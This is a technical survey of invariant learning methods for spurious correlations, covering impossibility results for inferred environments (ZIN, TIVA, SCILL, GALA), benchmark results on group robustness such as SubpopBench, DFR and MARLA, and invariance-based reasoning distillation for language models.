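In the paper that introduced TOFU, Bao and colleagues make a simple version of the argument. Colour is spurious when the task is to name the digit, but shape is spurious when the task is to name the colour. EIIL and Learning from Failure had both produced models that largely ignored colour on the digit task, and Bao and colleagues argue that these methods would also ignore colour on the colour task and so fail.

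If the labels contain no errors, they still indicate which feature is intended, because only that feature agrees with every label. For example, the label of a 7 printed in the usual colour of a 3 matches its shape in the digit task and its colour in the colour task. With noisy labels, the intended feature also disagrees with some labels, so this method of identifying it fails. *ZIN*, by Lin, Zhu and colleagues, uses noisy labels to construct two cases in which the images, the labels and every correlation between them are identical.

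### Two explanations of one dataset

The first case is Colored MNIST, where shape is invariant. In the second case, colour is invariant. There, the label copies the colour with probability 0.85 in both environments, and the shape copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

| | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape invariant, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
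| Shape invariant, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour invariant, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour invariant, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either case, environments pooled | 75% | 85% |

After pooling, both features agree with the label in 63.75% of images, only colour does in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. These shares are the same in both cases, so one could not tell the cases apart even with unlimited pooled data. With environment labels, one can tell them apart by checking which feature agrees with the label at the same rate in every environment.

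Now suppose that the spurious feature agrees with 10% of the test labels. A model that follows colour in a fraction q of the conflicts between colour and shape, and shape in the rest, has a test accuracy of 75 − 65q per cent in the first case and 10 + 75q per cent in the second. The best compromise is a q of about 0.46, which gives 45% accuracy in both cases, worse than guessing.

Lin and colleagues built the second dataset and compared four methods on both. The table gives test accuracy.

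| Method | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method without environment labels succeeded on one dataset and failed on the other. EIIL failed on the second dataset because its reference model had learned colour, which was the correct feature there.

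The paper's Theorem 1 extends the result to other distributions, because one can factor a joint distribution in any order. One can draw the spurious features first, then the label given those features, and then the invariant features given both, which produces exactly the same data with the roles of the spurious and invariant features exchanged. The theorem does not make the two explanations equally plausible. In the exchanged version of Waterbirds, the background would determine the species. Anyone who knows how the dataset was made would reject this, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

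### Using time or place to find the partition

Many datasets come with extra information about each example, such as when or where someone recorded it. The method in *ZIN*, which has the same name, uses such an auxiliary variable Z to infer environments. A small network ρ receives only Z and outputs the probability that an example belongs to each of K environments. The objective is

minimize over Φ and ω, maximize over ρ and ω_1, …, ω_K: R(ω, Φ) + λ Σ_k [R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ)]

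Here Φ is the representation, ω is a classifier shared by all environments, and ω_k is a classifier for environment k alone. R is the average loss, and R_k is the part of it that comes from environment k. The bracket measures how much R_k would fall if environment k had its own classifier. This reduction is zero if the shared classifier is already optimal there. Training adjusts the partition to maximize the reduction and the representation to make it small.

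Suppose Z records which of the two original environments each Colored MNIST image came from. For a representation that keeps only colour, the cross-entropy loss is 0.423 with a shared classifier and 0.413 with separate ones, so the penalty is 0.010. The penalty for shape is zero. Because colour's penalty is small, λ must exceed about 24 before a representation that keeps only shape scores better than one that keeps both shape and colour.

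If ρ could also use the labels, the method would fail. Dividing the images by whether colour matches the label would give colour a penalty of 0.42, but dividing them by whether shape matches would give shape a penalty of 0.56. The search could make any feature look spurious, and it would penalize shape more than colour. The auxiliary variable prevents this by limiting the possible partitions.

Lin and colleagues prove that two conditions on Z are sufficient for finding the invariant features X_v, and also necessary, given some technical assumptions:

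- For every partition based on Z, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v). H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, so this means that Z adds nothing about the label once the invariant features are known.
- For each spurious feature X_s, some partition based on Z satisfies H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is a positive constant. Z must therefore reveal a change in every spurious correlation.

The first condition rules out any Z that is a direct cause or effect of the label. It also rules out giving each example its own freely chosen weight, as EIIL does. The proofs cover linear representations and selecting features from a list, but not neural networks in general.

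The team tested the second condition with simulated data in which the spurious correlation varied along only one of two map coordinates. ZIN's worst accuracy across the test environments was 77.2% when Z was that coordinate and 16.8% when it was the other. Using the inputs and labels as Z, which violates the first condition, gave 58.9%.

### How much the extra information helps

In another simulation, a spurious correlation changed halfway through the period. Before the team added noise to both features, the invariant feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the spurious feature agreed 99.9% of the time in the first half and less often in the second. The next table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

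| Spurious feature's average agreement in training | ERM | EIIL | ZIN, using time | IRM with environment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

ZIN nearly matched IRM throughout. EIIL improved as the spurious correlation grew stronger, because its reference model then relied more on the spurious feature, but it did far worse than ERM when the invariant feature was the better predictor. HRM stayed at about 50%, so it had learned nothing useful.

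The house-price experiment used homes built up to 1950 for training, later homes for testing, and the construction year as Z. The average squared error was 0.33 for ZIN, 0.46 for HRM, 0.48 for ERM and 0.96 for EIIL. IRM, with the training years cut into five equal periods, had an error of 0.45, so ZIN's learned partition worked better than an obvious manual one. Adding the year to EIIL's inputs did not help, and adding it to HRM's lowered the average error only to 0.42.

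A CelebA experiment used smiling as the label and gender as the spurious feature. ZIN did not receive gender but could use up to seven other attributes. With one attribute, its worst accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with all seven. IRM, which received gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes, high cheekbones, was a questionable choice. Smiling raises the cheeks, so this attribute may be an effect of the label, which would violate the first condition.

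The choice of Z also mattered in classifying land cover in Africa from satellite data after training on other continents. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, which helps to predict vegetation. EIIL reached 64.8% without either, so its assumption probably held on this task.

### Looking for the auxiliary variable inside the input

Choosing Z requires some knowledge of what causes the label. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) try to avoid needing this knowledge by searching the input for features that are independent of the label. For example, the hour of a photo may affect its background but be unrelated to the species.

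The TIVA method relies on a causal argument. A feature that is independent of the label cannot be an effect of it, assuming "faithfulness", which means that no two causal influences cancel exactly. Any variable that is not a direct or indirect effect of the label gives no further information about the label once the label's direct causes are known, so the feature meets ZIN's first condition. Independence from the label is easier to test than the condition itself because the test does not require knowing the invariant features.

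TIVA does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because it relies on two extra assumptions, faithfulness and the existence of a suitable feature. Colored MNIST has no such feature, since nothing in an image apart from colour and shape indicates how reliable its colour is.

Tan and colleagues tested one version that selects input variables and another that learns a representation. On land cover, both reached about 68.3%, slightly above ZIN with location. On house prices, the version that learns a representation had an error of 0.31. On the CelebA task, its worst accuracy was 60.3%, below ZIN's 67.3%, and the version that selects variables reached 45.7%, below ERM. In the hardest time simulation, both versions scored about 34% in the worst environment, compared with 64.7% for ZIN.

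### When a majority and a minority are not enough

A partition can also fail when the reference model relies only on spurious features. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* makes this point with two criteria for inferred groups. Label balance requires every group to have the same mix of labels. Falsity exposure requires that a function of the spurious features be useless for predicting the label if it predicts the label equally well in every group.

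Splitting the data by a model's mistakes violates falsity exposure when there are two spurious features. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 90% of images and the object's colour does in 80%, and the two are independent given the label. A reference model that uses both follows the background whenever they conflict, so it classifies an image correctly when the background agrees with the label and misclassifies the rest. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in both groups, so it looks invariant, and IRM will discard the background and keep colour.

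Inferred groups can also differ in label balance, and this alone can make even an invariant feature violate IRM's constraint. On MNLI, EIIL's two groups contained 2.87 and 0.17 examples of one label for each example of another. If a feature that points to the first label is right 75% of the time when the two labels are equally common, it would be right 90% and 34% of the time in these groups.

The method proposed in reply, SCILL, has two steps:

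1. Sort the examples into groups with similar reference-model outputs. If the outputs in a group still differ clearly between labels, by a statistical test, split the group at the median output and repeat.
2. Give each example with label y in group g the weight P(y) / P(y | g), so that every group has the same mix of labels, and train with IRM or a similar method.

In the example with background and colour, the outputs take four values, one for each combination of the two features. Every group therefore has one background and one colour, so neither feature helps predict the label within a group. The paper proves that SCILL removes the spurious features if the reference model uses only those features and uses them as well as possible.

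The test case was a version of MNIST with 25% label noise and two spurious features, a colour and a small patch. The table gives test accuracy with the IRM penalty under three rules for choosing settings.

| Method | Ordinary validation data | Validation data split into inferred groups | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | not applicable | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
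| SCILL without weights | 51.0% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

A perfect split into majority and minority did no better than EIIL's split, reaching 63.9% when the settings were chosen using test data. The problem was therefore the form of the partition, not errors in inferring it. The weights were also essential.

The gain was smaller on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words do not reliably indicate that one sentence implies the other. After training on MNLI, accuracy was 64.9% for ERM, 65.4% for EIIL and 69.1% for SCILL. ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points across runs. The reference model used handcrafted syntactic features, so someone already had a good idea of what was spurious.

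### The defence: a bias that often holds

Defenders of inferred partitions usually argue that they do not need to work on every conceivable dataset. They rely on an inductive bias, an assumption that favours some explanations of the data over others. Lin and colleagues think such biases explain the good results of earlier methods, and ask researchers to state these assumptions openly.

Considerable evidence supports the most common assumption, that networks learn the spurious feature faster. Nam and colleagues' comparison of naming digits with naming colours is especially direct evidence because they swapped the tasks. Backgrounds in Waterbirds also tend to be easy to learn. The assumption is less safe when the user wants the easy feature, or when the intended feature is also simple.

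The next table lists the main assumptions, with a check that a user could try for each.

| Method | What it assumes | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL, SCILL | The reference model relies almost entirely on spurious features | Test the reference model on data with a known shift |
| Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice, FEED, XRM | Networks learn the spurious feature first | Train one network to predict each feature and compare their speed |
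| HRM | Spurious relations differ more between clusters than invariant ones | See whether the clusters match a recorded source or date |
| GEORGE | Groups within a class form separate clusters of features | Annotate a sample from each cluster |
| Learning to Split | The split that is hardest to generalize across follows a spurious feature | Look for wrong labels and unusually hard examples in the test part |
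| Predict then Interpolate, TOFU | Only spurious correlations differ between the known environments | Compare the correlations of suspected features |
| ZIN | Z adds nothing about the label beyond the invariant features | Add Z to a model built on features believed to be invariant |
| TIVA | Part of the input is independent of the label but affects how spurious features relate to it | Test the independence, then see whether spurious correlations vary with that part |

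Most of these checks need a suspected feature or data from outside the training distribution. No check that uses only the pooled inputs and labels can settle the question, because it would give the same result in both of Lin and colleagues' cases.

An assumption may also hold for a small dataset and fail for a larger one. According to Kasetty and colleagues, more data can shift a network from relying on a background texture to using a more complex rule that infers the environment from the input and adjusts the prediction accordingly. That would change what a reference model relies on, and therefore how it partitions the data.

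### Which feature is stronger?

Methods for learning on graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, differ on a related assumption. CIGA needs the invariant part of the graph to be more strongly correlated with the label than the spurious part, while DisC needs the opposite. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) adds that methods which infer or generate environments typically assume the spurious correlation is weak, since they may otherwise mistake the spurious part for the invariant one.

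In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) try to cover both cases. They first give their own impossibility example, in which the invariant part disagrees with 20% of the labels, and the spurious part disagrees with 10% in one environment and 30% in another. After pooling, both parts disagree with 20% of the labels, so exchanging them leaves the pooled data unchanged.

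GALA, a method for classifying graphs, relies on two minimal assumptions. Every spurious correlation must change across environments, and the same part of the graph, invariant or spurious, must be the stronger predictor in all of them. GALA divides the graphs by whether an assistant model classifies them correctly, and looks for what graphs with the same label have in common across the two sets. With correlation strengths of 0.7 for the invariant part and 0.9 for the spurious part, GALA reached 72.5% accuracy, against 42.7% for ERM and 43.6% for CIGA. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, GALA and CIGA both reached about 84%.

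Chen and colleagues state that the second assumption resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*, but it does not appear to. Colour is the stronger predictor in all four environments of that example, so both explanations satisfy the assumption and still produce the same data. GALA's theorem also assumes that the assistant's mistakes separate the spurious parts of the graphs, which fails if the assistant has learned the invariant part. The experiments don't test what happens when the invariant and spurious parts are swapped, because none of the four artificial datasets is a swapped version of another.

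Later methods rely on the strength of the spurious feature in other ways. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) treats an example as part of the minority if its features lie closer to another class's centre than to its own. According to its theorem, this separates the groups if the spurious feature is strong enough. The method skips any class in which it finds no such examples.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines how training on a new task changes a pretrained model's weights. Under its assumptions, the main direction of that change reveals the spurious factor with a two-part error, and more data reduces only one part. If the correlation is natural rather than surprising, the error bound guarantees nothing. The paper suggests that users inspect the main directions and judge which are worth removing.

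### What known environments can settle

Environment labels remove the ambiguity about which features are invariant only if the environments differ in the right ways. In one of the simulated two-feature examples in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), the first feature alone and the two features together are both invariant across two environments. When a third environment is added, only the first feature alone remains invariant.

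*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) states three conditions for a unique answer. Leaving out a true invariant predictor must break the invariance, adding a spurious one must break it too, and spurious predictors must not exactly compensate for an omitted invariant one. As in invariant causal prediction, the label's direct causes form an invariant set. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that this set stays invariant when variables that the label does not influence are added. Two further assumptions are both needed to exclude other sets. Without them, a set that omits some causes (if the first fails) or contains effects of the label (if the second fails) could also be invariant.

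Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how different the environments are with a number γ, based on how far the average values of the spurious features move between them. In a linear model with d dimensions, k of them invariant, the number of examples needed per environment grows in proportion to

k(d − k) / (m·γ²)

where m is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples, while doubling m only halves it. A few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones, provided that together they change every spurious direction.

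Even when the data determine the answer, computing it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve a search problem they assume to be hard. The result depends on that assumption and covers only the worst case, so it does not show that typical image datasets are this difficult.

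They suggest measuring how diverse the environments are before blaming an algorithm for a failure. Their practical measure takes each feature's correlation with the label, finds its range across environments, and reports the median over features. With colour and shape as the two features of Colored MNIST, the original environments score 0.1. Dividing the images by whether colour matches the label scores 1, and so does dividing them by whether shape matches. The measure can therefore show that given environments are too similar, but not whether an inferred partition exposes the right feature.

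*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a different check for constructed environments: at least one input feature must share 0.05 nats of information with the environment label, on the grounds that an invariance penalty otherwise has nothing to act on. The original environments of Colored MNIST would fail this test, because each colour and each digit shape is equally common in both. IRM still works on them because the relation between colour and class label changes from one environment to the other.

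## How inferred partitions have performed on group benchmarks, 2021 to 2026

Researchers cannot tell from pooled data whether a method's assumption about the spurious feature holds, so the main evidence for inferred partitions comes from benchmarks whose groups are already known. The scores in the original papers are hard to compare. For example, EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 64.5% in Bao and Barzilay's experiments to 87.3% in a table by Garg and colleagues, who took many of its figures from earlier papers. That 23-point difference is almost as large as the gap between ERM and group DRO in Creager and colleagues' paper. Comparisons that tune every method the same way are more informative, particularly when run by people who did not develop the methods.

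### SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench for their paper on subpopulation shift. It compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical data. The algorithms include Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure but not EIIL. For each algorithm, the team tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, kept the best one and repeated training with three random seeds. In total, they trained over 10,000 models.

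Besides Waterbirds, papers on inferred partitions rely mostly on three datasets, all of which are in SubpopBench.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Tell blond hair from dark in photographs | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 |
| CivilComments | Recognize toxic online comments | Mention of an identity, such as a religion | 148,304 | 1,003 |
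| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, or neither | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 |

Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the groups in training and test data can differ:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test data.
- Attribute imbalance: some values of an attribute are much rarer in training than others.
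- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer in training than others.
- Attribute generalization: the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training.

They measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the mutual information I between the attribute A and the label Y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

2·I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y))

I is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces the label's entropy H(Y). The group sizes in Waterbirds give a value of about 0.67. Yang and colleagues class MultiNLI as attribute imbalance and CivilComments as a mixture of attribute and class imbalance, and list neither under spurious correlation. Two of the field's four standard tests are therefore probably poor tests of whether a method removes a spurious feature.

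The next table gives worst-group accuracy in the benchmark's hardest setting, which has no group annotations in the training or validation data. Methods that need groups, such as group DRO, use the classes as groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 59.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 57.3% | 52.9% |
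| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 64.5% |
| Sampling classes equally | 70.0% | 74.1% | 61.0% | 66.8% | 64.3% |
| Classifier retraining (CRT) | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 66.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 66.2% |

On average, Just Train Twice was no better than ERM, and Learning from Failure was seven points worse. Just Train Twice gained most on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, raising worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 60.4%, but sampling the classes equally raised it to 74.3%. Across all the algorithms, Yang and colleagues found consistent gains for spurious correlations and class imbalance, little gain for attribute imbalance, and slightly worse results than ERM for attribute generalization.

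They also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone, because models that score higher on it often have lower precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. A model that detects 25 of them and raises 10 false alarms has a precision of 71% but misses half of the ill patients. A model that detects 45 and raises 95 false alarms is 90% accurate on both the ill and the healthy, but its precision is 32%.

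### Choosing a model without group annotations

Many methods that infer groups still use group annotations to choose their settings. Garg and colleagues list Just Train Twice, EIIL and DFR among those that need annotated validation data. In its developers' tests, Just Train Twice scored more than 20 points lower on both Waterbirds and CelebA when its settings were chosen by average validation accuracy instead. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Idrissi and colleagues that found a similar drop.

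The loss in accuracy depends on what replaces the annotations. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training. The table gives each rule's change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, relative to stopping at the best possible moment.

| Stop when this is highest | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | −5.0 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
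| Average of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −13.7 | −15.0 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy requires only the ordinary labels. It probably works because the worst group often belongs to the rarer class, as blond men and waterbirds on land do, so a model that recognizes the rarer class more readily also does better on that group. But worst-class accuracy reveals very little about differences within a class. If 5% of the waterbirds in the validation data are on land, a 20-point gain in accuracy on those birds raises accuracy on all waterbirds by only one point. On Colored MNIST, this method would select the wrong model, because colour is the better predictor in both classes.

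A method can lose little from missing annotations and still perform poorly without them. In SubpopBench, Just Train Twice without annotations scored nine points below ERM on CelebA and 33 points below the result its developers reported with annotated validation data. The annotations may not explain the whole 33-point gap, since the two teams also searched different settings.

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison because they ran the methods themselves, both with and without group annotations in the validation data. They used two sets of medical records, GRACE for patients with acute coronary syndrome and MIMIC-IV for intensive care. Without annotations, they chose settings by worst-class accuracy. AFR (automatic feature reweighting) retrains a network's last layer with more weight on examples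 that an ERM-trained model predicts poorly. CVaR DRO trains on the examples with the highest current loss.

| Method | GRACE, annotated | GRACE, not annotated | MIMIC-IV, annotated | MIMIC-IV, not annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 90.2% | 67.2% | 71.9% | 72.1% |
| AFR | 87.6% | 52.7% | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 88.9% | 88.7% | 76.2% | 38.3% |

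Each of the three methods lost at most about a point on one dataset, but two of them lost more than 30 points on the other. On average, worst-class accuracy is therefore a much better substitute than overall accuracy, but it can still fail badly. On GRACE, none of the three methods beat ERM, even with annotations.

Annotations help less when the validation data contain very few minority examples. With 20 such examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about nine points, more than the difference between many methods. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested five methods with little data and a very strong spurious correlation in both the training and validation sets, and found that the shortage of minority examples made model selection unreliable.

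Bender and colleagues ran group DRO and DFR once with the true groups and once with groups from SpRAy, which makes a heat map of the image regions that influenced each prediction and clusters the maps so that a person can label a whole cluster at once. SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and very small groups. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training data and needs no group labels, was the most consistent of the five methods. Bender is also one of its developers, so this result is not independent.

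### Balancing the data

Class-balanced sampling, which draws from each class equally often, requires no reference model, partition or group annotations, yet it beat Just Train Twice by four points on average in SubpopBench. It also scored highest of any method on CelebA in the annotation-free setting. It can help only when some labels are rarer than others, so it would do nothing on Colored MNIST.

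Group balancing, which Idrissi and colleagues studied in 2022, samples the groups equally often so that the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023), which introduced the SpuCo benchmark, found that group balancing could outperform existing methods and that ERM with data augmentation was a strong baseline. These results suggest that finding the right groups matters more than choosing a special training objective.

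Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, extended the benchmark to eight methods and five image datasets, training over 5,000 models. They tuned every method on validation data with group annotations. One experiment tested the common assumption that networks learn spurious features early, using two versions of a new dataset, SpuCoSun, with four classes and 16 groups. The spurious feature varies little in one version, so networks learn it quickly. It varies more in the other, so they learn it later, though still before the intended feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy. SPARE is another method that infers groups from a reference model.

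| Method | Spurious feature learned quickly | Spurious feature learned slowly |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| DFR | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Group balancing, true groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

When networks learned the spurious feature quickly, inferred groups worked about as well as the true ones. When they learned it slowly, Just Train Twice scored 14 points below group balancing, SPARE eight and EIIL four. Joshi and colleagues conclude that slowly learned features are harder for methods that infer groups, but EIIL's own accuracy did not fall. All the methods' gains came with lower average accuracy, which was 96% with ERM and between 76% and 89% with the others when the feature was learned slowly.

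These results are better for inferred partitions than SubpopBench's, partly because every method had annotated validation data.

### Retraining only the last layer

Both of the best methods in the SubpopBench table keep most of the ERM network unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed one of them, DFR, in 2022. It has three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, which combines the network's features into a prediction.
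3. Retrain the last layer on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common.

In the figures Garg and colleagues collected from earlier papers, DFR has a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 89.3% for group DRO. The last layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers provide, so DFR's success suggests that ERM networks already represent the bird's body and rely on the background only because the last layer gives it too much weight.

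CRT also retrains the last layer, but it balances the classes instead of the groups. Without group annotations, DFR has to balance the classes too, yet it scored 89.0% on Waterbirds in SubpopBench, against CRT's 76.3%. DFR probably did better because it retrains on validation images, which in Waterbirds are split evenly between the two backgrounds. On CelebA, whose validation images aren't balanced this way, DFR's advantage was only four points.

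To test the two parts of a network separately, Yang and colleagues balanced the data while training either the feature layers or the last layer, and used ordinary training for the other. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Main type of shift | Balanced training of the features | Balanced training of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
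| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations, all of the gain came from the last layer. A method that infers a partition and then retrains the whole network therefore needs to outperform a version that uses the same partition to retrain only the last layer. Otherwise, its gain is not evidence that the partition helped the network learn a new feature. ProME's partition, for example, had a ten-point advantage over one from a frozen model, but refitting the last layer removed that advantage.

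The argument applies only if ERM has learned the invariant feature. Most image networks in these benchmarks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned to recognize birds there. Shah and colleagues' networks, by contrast, relied entirely on the simplest feature in the data. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* makes the related criticism that starting from a pretrained model prevents an accurate evaluation of these methods.

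Gourabathina and colleagues go further than DFR by limiting how the last layer can change. Their method, MARLA, first trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data. It then gives each example in the remaining 20% a weight proportional to

exp(γ·(1 − p))

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 counts 55 times as much as one with p = 0.9. MARLA finds the few directions in which the features of the weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the network's outputs that uses only those directions.

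Without group annotations, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds, 82.8% on CelebA, 71.6% on CivilComments and 69.7% on MultiNLI. Retraining the whole last layer on the same data gave 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on CheXpert, where MARLA reached 75.3%. These results come from MARLA's developers. Their figures for ERM, Just Train Twice and DFR on the standard datasets match those in Yang and colleagues' SubpopBench, including the standard deviations, so they do not independently confirm that benchmark's results. The Waterbirds score also benefits from the balanced validation set, on which worst-class accuracy gives half its weight to birds on the wrong background.

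### Several spurious features at once

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and one annotated spurious attribute. A second binary attribute would double the number of groups from four to eight and make the smallest groups smaller. If two independent attributes each agreed with 95% of the labels in a dataset the size of Waterbirds, only about 12 of the 4,795 images would have labels that disagree with both. Splitting the data into correct and wrong predictions would not isolate these images, as the example with background and object colour showed.

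In the UrbanCars dataset, both the background and a second object in the picture correlate with the type of car. Joshi and colleagues included it in their comparison and found that the gap between worst-group and average accuracy was harder to close when there were more groups, even for methods given the true groups. With the same number of groups, having more classes made it harder to keep average accuracy high. The choice of hyperparameters also mattered more, and a poor choice could lower worst-group accuracy by over 70 points. For methods that infer groups, judging the quality of the groups directly cut the compute needed for the hyperparameter search by a factor of about 100, because it avoided training a final model for every setting.

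Someone may know about one spurious attribute but not another. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that every set of two or more groups contains at least one with this property: if group DRO omits it, either ERM already minimizes the worst loss over the remaining groups, or some solution that minimizes that loss has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

In one experiment on CivilComments, annotating only a single identity, such as whether a comment mentions Muslims, harmed worst-group accuracy over all the identities less than one might expect.

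| Method | Annotated identity: Black | Annotated identity: LGBTQ | Annotated identity: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 57.8% | 57.7% | 57.6% |
| Group DRO | 66.7% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| DFR | 66.5% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| MARLA | 66.1% | 66.8% | 65.2% |

Group DRO beat ERM by 15 to 19 points even though its groups left out most of the identities. Balancing toxic and harmless comments may account for much of this gain, as in earlier results on the dataset. The differences between the last three methods are mostly no larger than the variation between runs.

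*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the whole field and is an updated version of *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). It lists dozens of datasets but warns that most benchmarks test a narrow set of known spurious correlations, so a method can score well and still leave a model vulnerable to others. It also includes validating a method without true groups among the open problems.

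### Pretrained vision and language models

Better pretraining can raise worst-group accuracy without any partition. Yang and colleagues compared image networks pretrained on standard ImageNet, a larger version of it, and SWAG, a still larger collection, and found consistent gains at each step. Pretraining with human labels usually worked better than self-supervised pretraining. Vision transformers were not consistently better than older image networks, and on text the basic version of the language model BERT was already competitive with its alternatives.

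Fine-tuning can introduce new spurious correlations into a pretrained model. Ye and colleagues describe a robot controlled by a vision-language model that moved towards a drawer when its instruction had nothing to do with drawers, because drawers had appeared so often in its fine-tuning data. They also describe RaVL, which looks for spurious features among local regions of the image and then trains the model to focus on other regions. EIIL and Just Train Twice instead look for examples that contradict the spurious feature.

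### Reasoning and reward models

Generative language models are a harder case because they output long text rather than one of a few labels. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, note that earlier invariance methods were designed mainly for classification and that none had been adapted to the usual low-compute way of fine-tuning language models. Their method applies to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the written reasoning of a larger "teacher".

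The spurious features here are the subject matter and wording of a problem. A student that learns a type of calculation from questions about money may fail when the same calculation concerns doses of medicine. The method works as follows:

1. The teacher, GPT-4.5, extracts the logical structure of each problem from a bank of 50,000.
2. It writes a version of the problem in each of four domains: mathematics, medicine, law and science.
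3. For each of the student's adjustable weights, the method computes the gradient in every domain and the variance V of the four gradients.
4. It multiplies the average gradient by exp(−τV), with τ = 0.5, before updating the student.

If all four domains give a weight a gradient of 1, the variance is zero and the update keeps its full size. If the gradients are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the average is still 1, but the variance is 4 and the update shrinks to 14% of its full size. The update therefore changes a weight little when the domains disagree on it.

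The student was LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. On the reasoning benchmark ARB, it reached 79.4% accuracy on problems unlike those in training, compared with 65.1% for standard fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best of the other methods. Using an open model as the teacher lowered accuracy by about two points on average. Each pass through the data took twice as long as in standard fine-tuning.

This is evidence that comparing environments can help a language model reason, but not that an algorithm can find those environments in existing data. The teacher created them under instructions to keep the logic fixed while changing the subject, so the method is closer to IRM with hand-made environments than to EIIL.

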